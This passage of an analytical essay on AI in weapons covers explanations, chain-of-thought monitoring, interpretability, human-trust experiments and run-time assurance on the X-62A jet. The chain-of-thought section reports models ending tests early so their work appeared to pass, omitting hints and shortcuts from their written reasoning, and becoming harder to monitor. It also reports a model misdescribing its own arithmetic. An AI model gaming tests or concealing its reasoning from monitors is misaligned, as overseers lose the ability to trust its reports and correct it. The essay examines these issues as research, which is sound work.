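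A heat map can also mislead even when it does depend on the network. Wood retells an example from the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, in which software drew two heat maps for one photograph of a dog. One showed the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other the evidence for "transverse flute", yet the two maps were remarkably similar. A heat map shows which pixels influenced the network, but not how the network used them. Red on a turret is therefore weak evidence that the network recognised a turret.

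Accurate explanations don't necessarily help either. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Gagan Bansal and colleagues asked people to judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions, with advice from an AI about as accurate as they were. People and AI together did better than either alone. Adding explanations didn't improve the results further, but it made people more likely to accept the AI's advice, whether it was right or wrong.

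If an explanation raises acceptance of right and wrong advice by the same amount, it would do more harm when the machine is less accurate, which is also when users most need a warning. When the machine is right 80 per cent of the time, 20 per cent of the extra recommendations that users accept are wrong. If its accuracy drops to 25 per cent, as the air force recogniser's did with a new sensor, 75 per cent of them are wrong.

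This result seems to conflict with those of the DARPA teams that found explanations most useful when the AI was wrong. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues offer a plausible way to reconcile them in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023). They had people solve mazes with suggestions from a simulated AI. People caught more of its errors when the maze was hard and the explanation made the suggestion easy to check. That advantage shrank when the explanation was hard to follow. By this logic, a box drawn around a launcher's tube in an image should help, because an analyst can see whether the tube is there. A list of forty weighted factors behind a threat score probably won't, because checking them could take longer than assessing the target from scratch. But the experimental tasks were all low-stakes, and people deciding whether to use force may behave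 differently.

### Models that write out their reasoning

Many language models now write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer. This looks like an explanation, and it requires no added method. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step, so on a hard problem it writes down an intermediate result, which becomes part of the input for the next step. The text is therefore part of the calculation, unlike a heat map, which other software draws afterwards. This matters for weapons mainly because armed forces have begun to use language models in planning.

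A model's written reasoning can make cheating easier to detect. Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026) describes OpenAI's research on a model that sometimes ended software tests early so that its work appeared to pass. A monitor given only the model's actions detected 60 per cent of these cases, while one also given its reasoning detected 95 per cent.

But the written reasoning can also leave out what determined the answer. For Anthropic's *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025), researchers put hints about the answer into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet changed its answer to match a hint, its reasoning mentioned the hint only about one time in four, according to Naru News. A likely reason for the difference is that a model can follow a hint in a single step, without writing anything down, while trickery that takes many steps requires planning. If so, the written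 reasoning is least reliable for quick judgements, such as deciding that one source's report outweighs another's.

Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable account of what it does. Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes what happened when a penalty for taking shortcuts, or ways to score well without doing the task properly, fell on a model's written reasoning. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent during training. Terms associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less frequent in its reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggest shortcuts became 26 per cent more common. If the number of shortcuts also rose by 26 per cent, the number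 of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled.

This training run was small and did not feed into any product, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models. Google's comparison is still fairly convincing, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a similar run where the training process could not see the reasoning. If a defence ministry penalised a planning model for writing about unlawful options, the model's reasoning might likewise look cleaner without its plans being any better.

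Researchers from several AI laboratories warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) that models' written reasoning was a useful source of information but might be a fragile one. In March 2026 OpenAI still found this reasoning generally interpretable and easy to monitor. By November, OpenAI was predicting in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) that monitoring would become harder as models became more intelligent. Better base models and some design changes let a model solve more without writing anything down, and further training can increase its control over what its reasoning contains. Cheng points out that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro had more of this control than any current model, and that nobody knew this when it was released because the test for it did not yet exist.

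AI models are already becoming harder to monitor. OpenAI's safety document for its Astra model, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, reports that Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information about its misbehaviour than earlier models' reasoning did. According to Hashim, *The Information* reported that Astra used recurrent depth, a design that lets a model do more of its computation between written steps. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of each step was within a factor of two of GPT-4's, a model from 2023, so Astra would still have to write down much of its reasoning. In December, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, reported that several of the properties that make models monitorable had weakened.

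Some of this may be reversible. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, added a training stage that rewards a model when its reasoning helps a reader predict its output. They tried it on three models whose reasoning had become less revealing for different reasons, and monitoring improved in every case. However, reasoning can predict an output without describing its cause, just as a press officer can accurately announce what a government will do but give the wrong motive.

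### Reading a model's internals

Researchers can examine the values inside a model as it runs instead of relying on what it writes. They can train a probe, a small classifier, on these values to detect, for example, whether the model is processing a picture of a vehicle or a question it treats as dangerous. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, researchers change the values and see whether the output changes as expected.

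Work of this kind has shown that a model's explanation of its own arithmetic can be false. *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), by researchers at Anthropic, describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out its last digit, and the model combined them to get 95. When the researchers asked how it had done the sum, its answer described the standard school method of carrying the one. The model had apparently learned to explain addition from human texts, but learned to add in a different way. The researchers cautioned that their method captured only a fraction of the model's computation, and that analysing a prompt of a few dozen words could take several hours.

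Such methods are still a long way from explaining to an operator, in real time, why a weapon chose a target. According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, even OpenAI was not using them to back up its reading of Astra's written reasoning, though it was investing more in alternatives. A drone's recogniser is far smaller than a language model, so it should be easier to examine, but a team that retrained it every week would have to re-examine it each time.

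### Who needs an explanation

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, wants the law to require that people be able to understand and explain how a weapon works. When a weapon kills the wrong people, investigators have to establish whether the cause was the design, the data, or a commander who used it in the wrong place. If nobody can explain what the weapon did, responsibility is hard to assign. Civilian law already sets similar requirements for automated decision systems and makes explanation part of what is owed to the people they harm. Article 36 accepts that its rule would prohibit some kinds of system. The rule would also give governments a standard for reviewing weapons during development, and help courts judge the use of those that remained legal. Winter (2026) argues similarly in *Suspicious Minds* that AI in general must not become more capable at the expense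 of people's ability to scrutinise it.

The failures of heat maps complicate this proposal. A loosely worded duty to explain could be met with a heat map that would look the same if the weights in the weapon's network were random, and a court might believe it. Investigators also need information that is simpler than an explanation of a network, such as which version of the software was running, what data it received, and what people said and ordered. The cause of the Vincennes crew's altitude error is still uncertain partly because nobody recorded what the crew said to one another.

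Wood agrees that explanations are valuable, but mainly to the engineers who design a system and the people who investigate its faults. Wood thinks weapons that run on simple rules don't need them. When a weapon operates unsupervised, nobody is there to read an explanation during the attack. An explanation given in advance would have to cover every angle, temperature and lighting condition under which the weapon might encounter a target. A complete explanation would be too long to use, and one short enough to use would be incomplete.

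When a person does supervise the weapon, Wood worries that a short explanation may omit the feature that the machine got wrong, and that nobody will have time to read a long one in combat. Commanders may also believe that anyone with general training can operate any system that provides explanations, and so cut training on the particular weapon. Explanations would then be a safeguard that created a new way to fail, like the standby order for Patriot launchers. This is a prediction, but Bansal's results make it more plausible.

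Much of this argument rests on the speed of combat, so it is weaker when users have time to think. An analyst who reviews a proposed target the day before a strike can study an explanation, compare it with other evidence and ask for more. The roles of developer and user also sometimes overlap. Ukrainian units that report a drone's mistakes to the people who retrain it are helping with troubleshooting, and Wood thinks explanations are useful for that.

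Wood (2026), in *AI, Trust, and Teaming*, would rely on people's experience with a system instead of explanations, much as a handler relies on experience with a patrol dog. Wood proposes that people who work with opaque systems should think of themselves as handlers instead of users. The term makes it clear that they are responsible for what the system does, as a handler is for a dog. It also implies that they train with one particular system until they know its habits. Wood accepts that the comparison is imperfect and treats it as a starting point.

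This approach also requires more than one kind of trust. Wood draws on the psychologists Bertram Malle and Daniel Ullman, who found that people use the word in four senses, to describe someone as capable, reliable, sincere or ethical. A targeting system might find and hit enemy vehicles every time but take no account of civilians standing beside them. Another might strike less often because its designers built in restraint. A single trustworthiness score would hide this difference, and so would an explanation of only why each system classified an object as a tank.

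Wood and Rebera argue that trained judgement can make up for some of the opacity. In their example, a security system flags an unarmed person as a threat. The officer looks at the video, sees no weapon and does nothing. Independent evidence about the person, and time to look at it, prevent harm even though the officer never learns why the software made the mistake. In a weapon that fired by itself, the same mistake could kill someone. Wood and Rebera also treat judgement as a limited resource, so the officer might check the tenth alert of the day carefully but barely look at the three-hundredth.

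The evidence on explanations somewhat supports Wood's preference for experience and testing, but experience also has weaknesses. Drills, for example, taught Patriot crews to trust the missile symbol. Handlers learn a dog's limits by seeing it fail in training, and operators would likewise need exercises in conditions where the weapon makes mistakes. They would also need the weapon to stay the same. Engineers might retrain a drone's recogniser four times while its operator is on a month's leave, whereas a handler would still know the dog after the same absence.

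## Experiments on trust in machine advice about using force

Wood's handlers would learn from experience when to doubt a machine. Experimenters can test how well people do this by giving them some wrong advice and counting how often they take it. In one such experiment, students gave up about half of their correct answers when a robot contradicted them at random. In another, US Army cadets accepted about one in twelve wrong recommendations. Both the people and the tasks differed, as the cadets could check the advice against a picture, while the students had to rely on memory.

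### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to judge from an aircraft's shape whether it belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Participants had five practice rounds with feedback, then ten test rounds in which parts of the aircraft were hidden and they had 7 or 10 seconds to look. In most test rounds, they received a recommendation after answering and could then change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as an AI or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still in testing. They decided at random whether the advice was right, so its accuracy did not depend on the description.

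Reliance on the AI rose and then fell as people's background in AI increased, as measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. People with the least background changed their answer after AI advice 20 per cent of the time. The rate peaked at 25 per cent in the middle of the range and fell to 16 per cent at the top. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it. In their view, complete novices are wary of AI, people with slight knowledge trust it too readily, and people who know more have learned its limits.

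The curve shows how often people changed their answers, but not how often they were wrong to do so. Someone who rarely changes an answer may be rejecting good advice. Another result supports the paper's interpretation. Among people who had done badly in practice, the rate of using the AI's advice accurately rose with AI background, from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent. But few people had much expertise, and only 25 of the 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly. The task was also very hard. The average participant got 2.65 of the five practice rounds right, when guessing would give 2.5, and people who are guessing do no worse by taking advice that is right half the time.

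For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point in May 2025 and compared them with 702 civilians from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could check the aircraft against a guide, the civilians switched to the AI's answer in an estimated 18.2 per cent of the cases where it was wrong, and the cadets in 8.3 per cent. These estimates allow for differences in age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, and their margins of error don't overlap.

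The paper suggests that West Point's training in decision-making and AI may explain the difference, but doesn't claim to prove it. The cadets took the test three years after the civilians, by which time chatbots had become common. They also got 77 per cent of practice rounds right, against the civilians' 52 per cent, and a statistical adjustment may not fully remove that advantage. AI background, the basis of the earlier curve, did not predict errors in the new analysis. That analysis tested only for a straight-line effect, so the result neither refutes nor confirms the curve.

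Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 per cent of rounds, and conclude that whatever protected the cadets from bad advice did not make them more open to good advice. The 45 per cent is probably inflated. Only about half of the advice was correct, so the figure would mean that people rejected roughly nine out of ten correct recommendations. The civilian total of 1,592 rounds is also close to the number of all easier rounds with AI advice (702 × 5 × 4/9 = 1,560), so it seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a correct first answer, and to count keeping that answer as a rejection.

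Assuming half of the AI's advice was right, a rough estimate from the same counts suggests that it slightly improved the cadets' answers and worsened the civilians'. The cadets would have switched to a right answer about 29 times and to a wrong one 20 times, while the civilians would have switched to a right answer about 78 times and to a wrong one 143 times.

### Advice that people could not check

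Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, found much greater deference. The researchers first showed participants pictures of children and of the damage from a drone strike, so that they would take the task seriously. Participants then flew a simulated drone to 12 places. At each one they saw eight aerial pictures for 0.65 seconds each, marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which symbol it had carried. After they answered, a robot gave its own answer, which contradicted theirs at random half of the time and was not based on any analysis of the pictures. Participants could then change their answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

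The researchers ran this experiment with 135 students in a laboratory and 423 adults online. When the robot disagreed, the students reversed their answer 58.3 per cent of the time and the online group 67.3 per cent. In those rounds the students' accuracy fell from 72.1 to 53.8 per cent, and the online group's from 65.0 to 41.3 per cent. It made little difference whether the robot was physically present or on a screen. Online, people reversed their answers 65 per cent of the time when the robot was a plain machine that showed its answers in a text box, compared with 68 per cent when it was humanlike.

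These rates combine correct and incorrect first answers, but the students' accuracy figures allow an estimate for each. Let c be the percentage of answers that changed from right to wrong, and w the percentage that changed from wrong to right:

c + w = 58.3  
c − w = 72.1 − 53.8 = 18.3

This gives c = 38.3 and w = 20.0, so the students reversed about 53 per cent of their correct answers (38.3 out of 72.1) and 72 per cent of their incorrect ones (20.0 out of 27.9). The estimate assumes that their first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot then disagreed. That assumption seems to fail for the online group, because the same calculation gives a higher reversal rate for correct answers than for incorrect ones, and Holbrook and colleagues found the opposite.

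"Overtrust" is a slightly harsh word for this behaviour. People were only about 55 per cent confident in their first answers, and nobody told them which answers were right. The robot had told them it could make mistakes, but they could not easily tell that it was guessing. A robot that was right 90 per cent of the time would still have disagreed with a typical student in about four rounds out of 12, and this one disagreed in six. Deferring to a partner who seems more capable is reasonable if the impression is sound. It is worrying, though, that people formed this impression on so little evidence. The online group rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 out of 5 and their own at 2.9, although they had never seen proof that it got anything right.

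The two experiments' results probably differ largely because people could check the advice in only one of them. Participants could compare an aircraft's tail with the guide, but they couldn't look again at a picture shown for two-thirds of a second. The robot's partners also kept their answers more often when they had been surer of them at the start. Other differences may have contributed, such as the robot repeating its objection before people decided whether to fire. Officers who review a recommended target fall somewhere between these cases, depending on whether they can see the original evidence or only the software's summary of it.

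### Human advisers have a similar effect

People also defer to other people, so an experiment with only a machine adviser can't show that participants defer because the adviser is a machine. In the nine-country study, participants changed their answers most often when the advice came from a well-tested human analyst. The West Point cadets changed theirs after 6.5 per cent of AI recommendations and 6.1 per cent of human ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

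Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025), in *Robots in the moral loop*, found the same after much longer contact. For three months, 62 US military cadets worked through command exercises with an assistant that helped to gather intelligence and validate targets. Forty-one of them worked with a robot that had a humanlike face, and 21 with a person. The cadets then had to trade soldiers' lives against civilians' in an imaginary war, on a five-step scale. Sacrificing all the soldiers would kill about 6 million people, and sacrificing all the civilians about 4 million.

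After the assistant advised them to minimise total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot assistant changed their choice, as did 10 of the 21 with a human one. The assistant then gave the opposite advice, to protect civilians, and 28 of those 30 changed again. With groups this small, the true difference between robot and human could be about 25 percentage points in either direction. Every cadet received advice, so some may have changed only because the researchers asked them again. The dilemma has no correct answer, so the experiment measures influence and can't show whether the cadets trusted the assistant too much.

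If people respond to machines much as they do to human advisers, armed forces already have some relevant experience, because staff officers have always had to challenge one another's assessments. The main difference is that one program may advise many officers at once.

### What officers say they would trust

Surveys of more senior personnel measure attitudes instead of decisions. In October 2023 Paul Lushenko, an army officer and professor at the US Army War College, surveyed officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges, which train many future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine short scenarios about a new AI technology in a large war (Lushenko 2026, *AI, trust, and the war room*). Lushenko randomly varied nine features of the scenarios, such as the technology's precision, how many civilians died and who regulated the technology. The officers rated their trust on a five-point scale,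 which Lushenko rescaled to 0 to 1.

Trust averaged 0.68 when humans and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. It was 0.70 at the highest precision and 0.59 at the lowest. International regulation raised trust, but whether China or Russia had adopted the same technology made no clear difference. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, and trust fell to 0.47 in the scenarios with the most deaths.

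On the whole these officers leaned towards trust, since 0.5 is the neutral point and the other averages that Lushenko quotes lie between 0.58 and 0.70. Lushenko nevertheless interprets the answers as evidence of scepticism, and one officer did write, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is." The scenarios describe a technology that army units use in battle, although Lushenko presents the survey as being about strategic decisions. The officers also read what the technology had achieved and whom it had killed, so their answers show more about what they value in a weapon than about how well they would judge one whose performance they didn't yet know.

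The sample was also small. *Trust but verify*, Lushenko's Modern War Institute article on the same survey, reports that it included nearly 100 officers and notes that they don't represent the US military as a whole. A month later, nearly 500 cadets in university officer-training programmes answered the same questions. They trusted AI more than the senior officers did and were more willing to work with less accurate systems, especially if these contributed a lot to the mission. People can say they are generally willing to work with AI and still reject a particular piece of bad advice, so this finding doesn't necessarily contradict the caution of the West Point cadets.

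Trusting a system is also different from supporting its use. *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"* (Kreps, George and Lushenko, 2023) proposed that Americans' willingness to use AI exceeds their trust in it. *US military officers can approve the use of AI-enhanced military technologies* (Lushenko, 2023) reported a similar gap among officers and called it a serious problem, though it need not always be one. A commander might sensibly approve a doubtful system for a narrow task under close supervision. The danger is that the crew don't hear about the commander's doubts and may take the approval as proof that the system works.

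### Why people check too little or too much

Checking a reliable machine takes time and rarely finds an error. If a system errs once in 1,000 outputs and each check takes a minute, an operator spends nearly 17 hours on checks for every error found, so it isn't surprising that people stop checking. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more errors of this kind when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Making a machine more accurate can therefore make its remaining errors harder to catch.

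Time pressure and workload make checking even harder. The harder rounds of the nine-country study gave people less time and hid more of the aircraft. In those rounds, people were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to change their answers after AI advice. The increase was about the same with human advisers. Because time and visibility changed together, the study can't separate their effects.

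People may also check a machine's advice less because they feel that the machine shares the responsibility, though the evidence for this is more indirect. Lushenko found weak signs that officers who favoured congressional approval of military AI trusted the technology more, and suggested that such approval might shield commanders from blame. This motive is plausible, but the survey did not test it.

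Long use of a machine can weaken people's judgement, usually because skills fade without practice, but also because people can learn the machine's mistakes. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases* (2023), people who had sorted images with help from a biased AI kept making its errors after the researchers took it away. These errors did not decline over the remaining trials, as they might have if people were merely out of practice, and they spread to ambiguous images. An armed force that plans to fall back on human judgement when the software fails would need to know that this judgement was still independent of the software.

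Horowitz and Kahn cite research in which people became more distrustful of a system after seeing it fail, even if it was normally very reliable. Confidence in one's own ability can also make people trust a system less. Participants with a perfect practice score changed their answers after AI advice 18 per cent of the time, compared with over 25 per cent for those who got every practice round wrong. This is sensible when the confidence is justified. But in other research that Horowitz and Kahn cite, people blamed themselves for a poor AI's mistakes and so relied on it even more.

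When a machine is usually right, a suspicious reviewer can reject more right recommendations than wrong ones. Suppose a machine makes 1,000 recommendations and 950 are correct. A reviewer who catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones but also rejects 10 per cent of the right ones will stop 40 errors and lose 95 good recommendations. That loss may be well justified if each error would kill a family, but disastrous if each recommendation is a warning of an incoming missile.

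Real cases of under-trust are hard to identify. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes's shooting down of a passenger plane, saying that the ship's Aegis combat system had identified the aircraft as an airliner and the crew rejected this. The official investigation doesn't support that account, since Aegis could not recognise aircraft types.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them

One common proposal is to make people decide before they see the machine's advice. The aircraft and drone experiments all did this, and the students still reversed more than half of their answers when the robot disagreed. Without a comparison group that saw the advice first, nobody can tell whether deciding first reduced the reversals. It probably helps most when people can go back to the evidence after a disagreement. Holbrook and colleagues suggest also requiring people to take time to think, or giving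 advice only on request, and cite an experiment on planning healthy meals in which such measures reduced over-reliance on AI.

Telling users how far to trust a system has mixed results. The West Point cadets changed their answers after 8.5 per cent of recommendations from well-tested advisers and 4.6 per cent from those still in testing. The young civilians changed theirs at nearly the same rate for both, 11.7 and 11.4 per cent. In this experiment the well-tested adviser was no more accurate than the other, so the cadets were responding to a false label, although Kahn and colleagues treat their response as a sign of well-calibrated trust. Labels and confidence scores help only if they are accurate, and those of the air force's missile recogniser were not.

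Having a second AI comment on the first one's advice doesn't reliably help either. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes and whether offenders would reoffend. All of them saw an AI's recommendation, and some also saw a language model's analysis of it. The two formats of analysis tested in this part of the study made no significant difference to people's accuracy or to how often they followed wrong advice or rejected right advice. Explanations of AI advice have also had mixed results.

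Training on a system's failures is the most natural remedy for crews who have only seen it succeed. Lyell and Coiera's review indirectly supports this, since people stayed more alert when accuracy varied. The West Point results are consistent with a benefit from training, but the cadets' education covered much more than machine errors. Too many staged failures could also teach crews to ignore a good system. Instructors would have to show crews the conditions in which the system fails, so that they trust it less in rain or among buildings without losing trust in it on a clear day in the desert.

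### From volunteers to soldiers

Experiments with students and online volunteers can show that changing the advice changes people's decisions, because the researchers assign the advice at random. They can also show which conditions make the effect larger. There is no obvious reason why soldiers' memory or attention should work differently. But the percentages don't apply to a real headquarters, because the participants had little at stake. The online volunteers earned $4.50, and the West Point cadets received a bonus of 0.1 per cent of their course marks. Real consequences might make people check more carefully, or make them more eager to share the decision with a machine.

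The advice was also wrong far more often than that of any system an armed force would knowingly buy. This lets researchers observe many errors in ten or 12 rounds, but it leaves out the long run of correct advice that makes people stop checking. The cadet study lasted three months but did not record how often the assistant made mistakes or whether the cadets caught them. The aircraft and drone experiments used a label or a robot with prearranged answers as their "AI", not a current AI model. These experiments therefore measured how people respond to what they believe is AI. A current language model that could argue for its advice might be more persuasive, or its arguments might give people something to check.

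People in these experiments also decided alone. Kahn and colleagues point out that a real unit's standing procedures may call for more trust in a system than its accuracy warrants. The fault then lies with senior commanders, and a test of individual bias would not detect it. The Patriot crews of 2003, whom the army had drilled to trust their system, might have performed well in an experiment that left the choice to them.

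These experiments provide almost no evidence on one half of automation bias, the tendency to miss what a machine does not flag. In the aircraft experiments, participants who received no advice had no second chance to change their answer, so the researchers could not measure this tendency. Measuring it in soldiers would require an exercise with weeks of mostly ordinary work and occasional real threats that the software had been set to ignore.

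## An AI-flown fighter jet and the software that limits it

The participants in those experiments had to rely on their own judgement to catch a machine's errors, but engineers can also write software that blocks some errors automatically. In September 2023, AI agents flew the X-62A, a modified two-seat F-16, in mock dogfights (close-range air combat) against an F-16 with a human pilot. Nobody could fully explain the agents' manoeuvres, but the aircraft carried software meant to keep the agents within fixed limits, for example to stop them from hitting the ground. Such limits can make a controller trained by machine learning much more predictable if engineers can measure the danger and specify it precisely. Engineers can do this for height above the ground, but they have no comparable way to measure whether a person is a civilian.

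### Learning to dogfight by trial and error

DARPA began its Air Combat Evolution programme in 2019 to develop AI that pilots would trust with close combat while they managed the wider battle. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (2021), which describes one early entry, explains that the programme started with dogfighting because human pilots also must master its basic manoeuvres before attempting harder missions. In August 2020 eight teams competed in a simulator. The winning agent beat an F-16 pilot five fights to none, according to the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which built the simulation.

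Developers trained the agents with reinforcement learning, a kind of machine learning that uses trial and error instead of labelled examples. An agent chooses a control movement, the simulator works out the result, and a scoring rule awards or deducts points. Developers might award points for getting behind the opponent and deduct them for hitting the ground. Training then adjusts the agent's parameters to make movements that led to high scores more likely. The programme's agents went through "billions" of simulations, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*.

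An agent learns only what its simulator and scoring rule contain. These agents consistently beat human pilots in simulation, but the simulations had no rules against overloading the aircraft's structure, so some wins may have depended on manoeuvres that would have damaged a real F-16. Engineers had to add these limits before the real flights.

Deducting points for dangerous flying during training doesn't rule it out. Suppose a win earns 10 points and a crash loses 100. A manoeuvre that raises the chance of winning by 30 percentage points and the chance of crashing by one percentage point adds an average of 3 points from wins and subtracts 1 for crashes, so training will favour it. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) note in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that developers find it hard to weight such penalties correctly, and that penalties in training do not guarantee safety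 in use.

### The test flights

AI agents first flew the X-62A in December 2022. The Department of Defense counted 21 test flights between then and September 2023, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024), but Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that all 21 came before the dogfights. Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software during the testing. Engineers reprogrammed the agents almost daily during three test periods, according to TWZ's *AI Is Now Dogfighting With Fighter Pilots In The Air*.

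DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) mentions some differences between the first flights and the simulations, but no major problems. Some corrections came from pilots' experience. *Autonomy for the World*, by Shield AI, one of the companies involved, describes a rule of thumb that ties an aircraft's closing speed to its distance from the opponent. Engineers built the rule into the agents' training, and Shield AI reports that gun approaches immediately became safer and more precise.

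In the dogfights, the agents flew defensively at first, then offensively, and finally nose to nose with the other F-16. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second apart. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch off the AI, and never had to during the dogfights. But one second would have given them little chance to correct a sudden wrong turn, so at the closest point everyone's safety depended heavily on the software.

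The team also reported that the agents broke none of the training rules. This record is encouraging but small. By the same calculation as for the target recogniser, even 21 flights without a takeover are compatible with a true takeover rate of about 13 per cent. Each flight included several tests, which makes the record somewhat stronger, but no single version of the software flew all 21. The air force's announcement also omits how often the software limits intervened, which matters because an agent that never reached them would deserve much more trust than one they stopped ten times a flight.

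The results of the dogfights are classified. Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, said in December 2023 that in DARPA's work the AI "wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He argued that people who tried to intervene would lose because the best pilot takes a few tenths of a second to act and the AI takes about a microsecond. However, *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an air force test pilot, notes that the X-62A work did not include real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries.

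### How run-time assurance works

The X-62A had "safety trips", which TWZ describes as code to keep the aircraft within its permitted flight envelope, avoid collisions and prevent improper use of weapons, which in these tests were simulated. They appear to be a form of run-time assurance, a method of checking a controller's commands while the machine is operating. Hobbs and colleagues describe a common design with three parts. The main controller can be a neural network or a human pilot. A monitor checks its commands, and a backup controller performs a simple manoeuvre that engineers have verified in advance. The system repeats the following steps many times a second:

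1. The main controller proposes an action.
2. The monitor predicts where the aircraft would be a moment later if it took that action.
3. The monitor calculates whether the backup manoeuvre, started from that point, would keep the aircraft within its limits.
4. If it would, the proposed action goes ahead. If it wouldn't, the backup controller takes over immediately.

F-16s have carried a system of this kind since 2014, with the human pilot as the main controller. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn of nearly 9g, nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

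For a simplified example, suppose a learned controller is diving an aircraft at a steady 800 feet per second, 30 degrees below the horizontal, so that it loses 400 feet of height every second. The limit is 500 feet above the ground. The backup manoeuvre takes one second to roll the wings level and then pulls up at 5g, as the F-16's system does. Gravity cancels about 1g of this, which leaves 4g, or about 129 feet per second squared, to curve the flight path upwards. The height needed is:

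roll: 400 × 1 = 400 feet  
radius of the pull-up: 800² / 129 ≈ 4,960 feet  
height lost in the pull-up: 4,960 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 665 feet  
total: about 1,065 feet

The monitor therefore allows an action only if the aircraft's next height, minus 1,065 feet, is at least 500 feet. Suppose it checks ten times a second, so the aircraft drops 40 feet between checks. At 1,640 feet, the controller proposes to keep diving. The monitor allows this because the backup could still level out at 535 feet if it took over at the next height, 1,600 feet. At 1,600 feet, the controller again proposes to keep diving. The monitor rejects this because the backup would level out at 495 feet if it took over at 1,560. The backup pulls up immediately instead, and the aircraft levels out at about 535 feet.

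A monitor that checked only the current height would not have acted until the aircraft reached 500 feet, and the aircraft would have crashed. A monitor can also intervene too early. To find the right moment for the F-16's system, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to. The designers concluded that a recovery was not a nuisance if it started less than 1.5 seconds before the last possible moment. In the example, the margin is about 1.3 seconds (535 / 400). Raising the limit to 1,000 feet would increase the margin to at least 2.5 seconds, and a pilot flying low on purpose would probably find the system a nuisance.

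### What the limits make predictable

Even with a monitor, a commander can't foresee which way a learned agent will turn, but can expect the aircraft to stay above 500 feet as long as the monitor's information and assumptions are correct. The monitor's interventions are also easy to explain. A log could show that the aircraft pulled up because its predicted lowest point was 495 feet, though not why the agent was diving. The monitor would not make the agent reliable at its job, because the aircraft could stay within all its limits and still lose fights.

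The guarantee does not depend on how the main controller works, so engineers don't have to verify it again each time they change that controller. This saves a lot of work when they reprogram agents almost daily. In 2024 Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the air force's test pilot school, called machine learning "not fully understandable" and said that neither civil nor military authorities had a way to certify learned agents for flight-critical systems. With run-time assurance, authorities could certify the monitor and the backup instead. Hobbs and colleagues warn, however, that this does not remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.

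### Limits that engineers cannot write

A monitor needs accurate information to work safely. If an F-16's navigation system failed, the recovery software could roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the software checks the systems it depends on and does not act if one has failed. Limits can also conflict. An aircraft with separate monitors for the ground and for a no-fly boundary might cross the boundary to avoid the ground. Like redundant units, monitors add complexity, and they give an attacker more ways to interfere.

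The Department of Defense described some of the rules for the X-62A's agents as ethical requirements, including weapons engagement zones and clear avenues of fire. Software can check these geometrically, by calculating whether a target is inside a zone or a friendly aircraft is in the line of fire. The second calculation requires data on which aircraft are friendly and where they are. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had tracked it accurately but had not identified it as friendly.

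Sensors can measure position and speed, but they cannot directly measure the roles and conduct that determine how the law treats a person. A man with a rifle may be a soldier, a farmer guarding livestock or a fighter trying to surrender. Engineers could write the rule "do not fire at civilians", but the monitor would need a classifier to identify them. If that classifier had also learned from examples, it could be wrong while reporting high confidence, as the air force's missile recogniser was, and the monitor would then allow an attack on a civilian.

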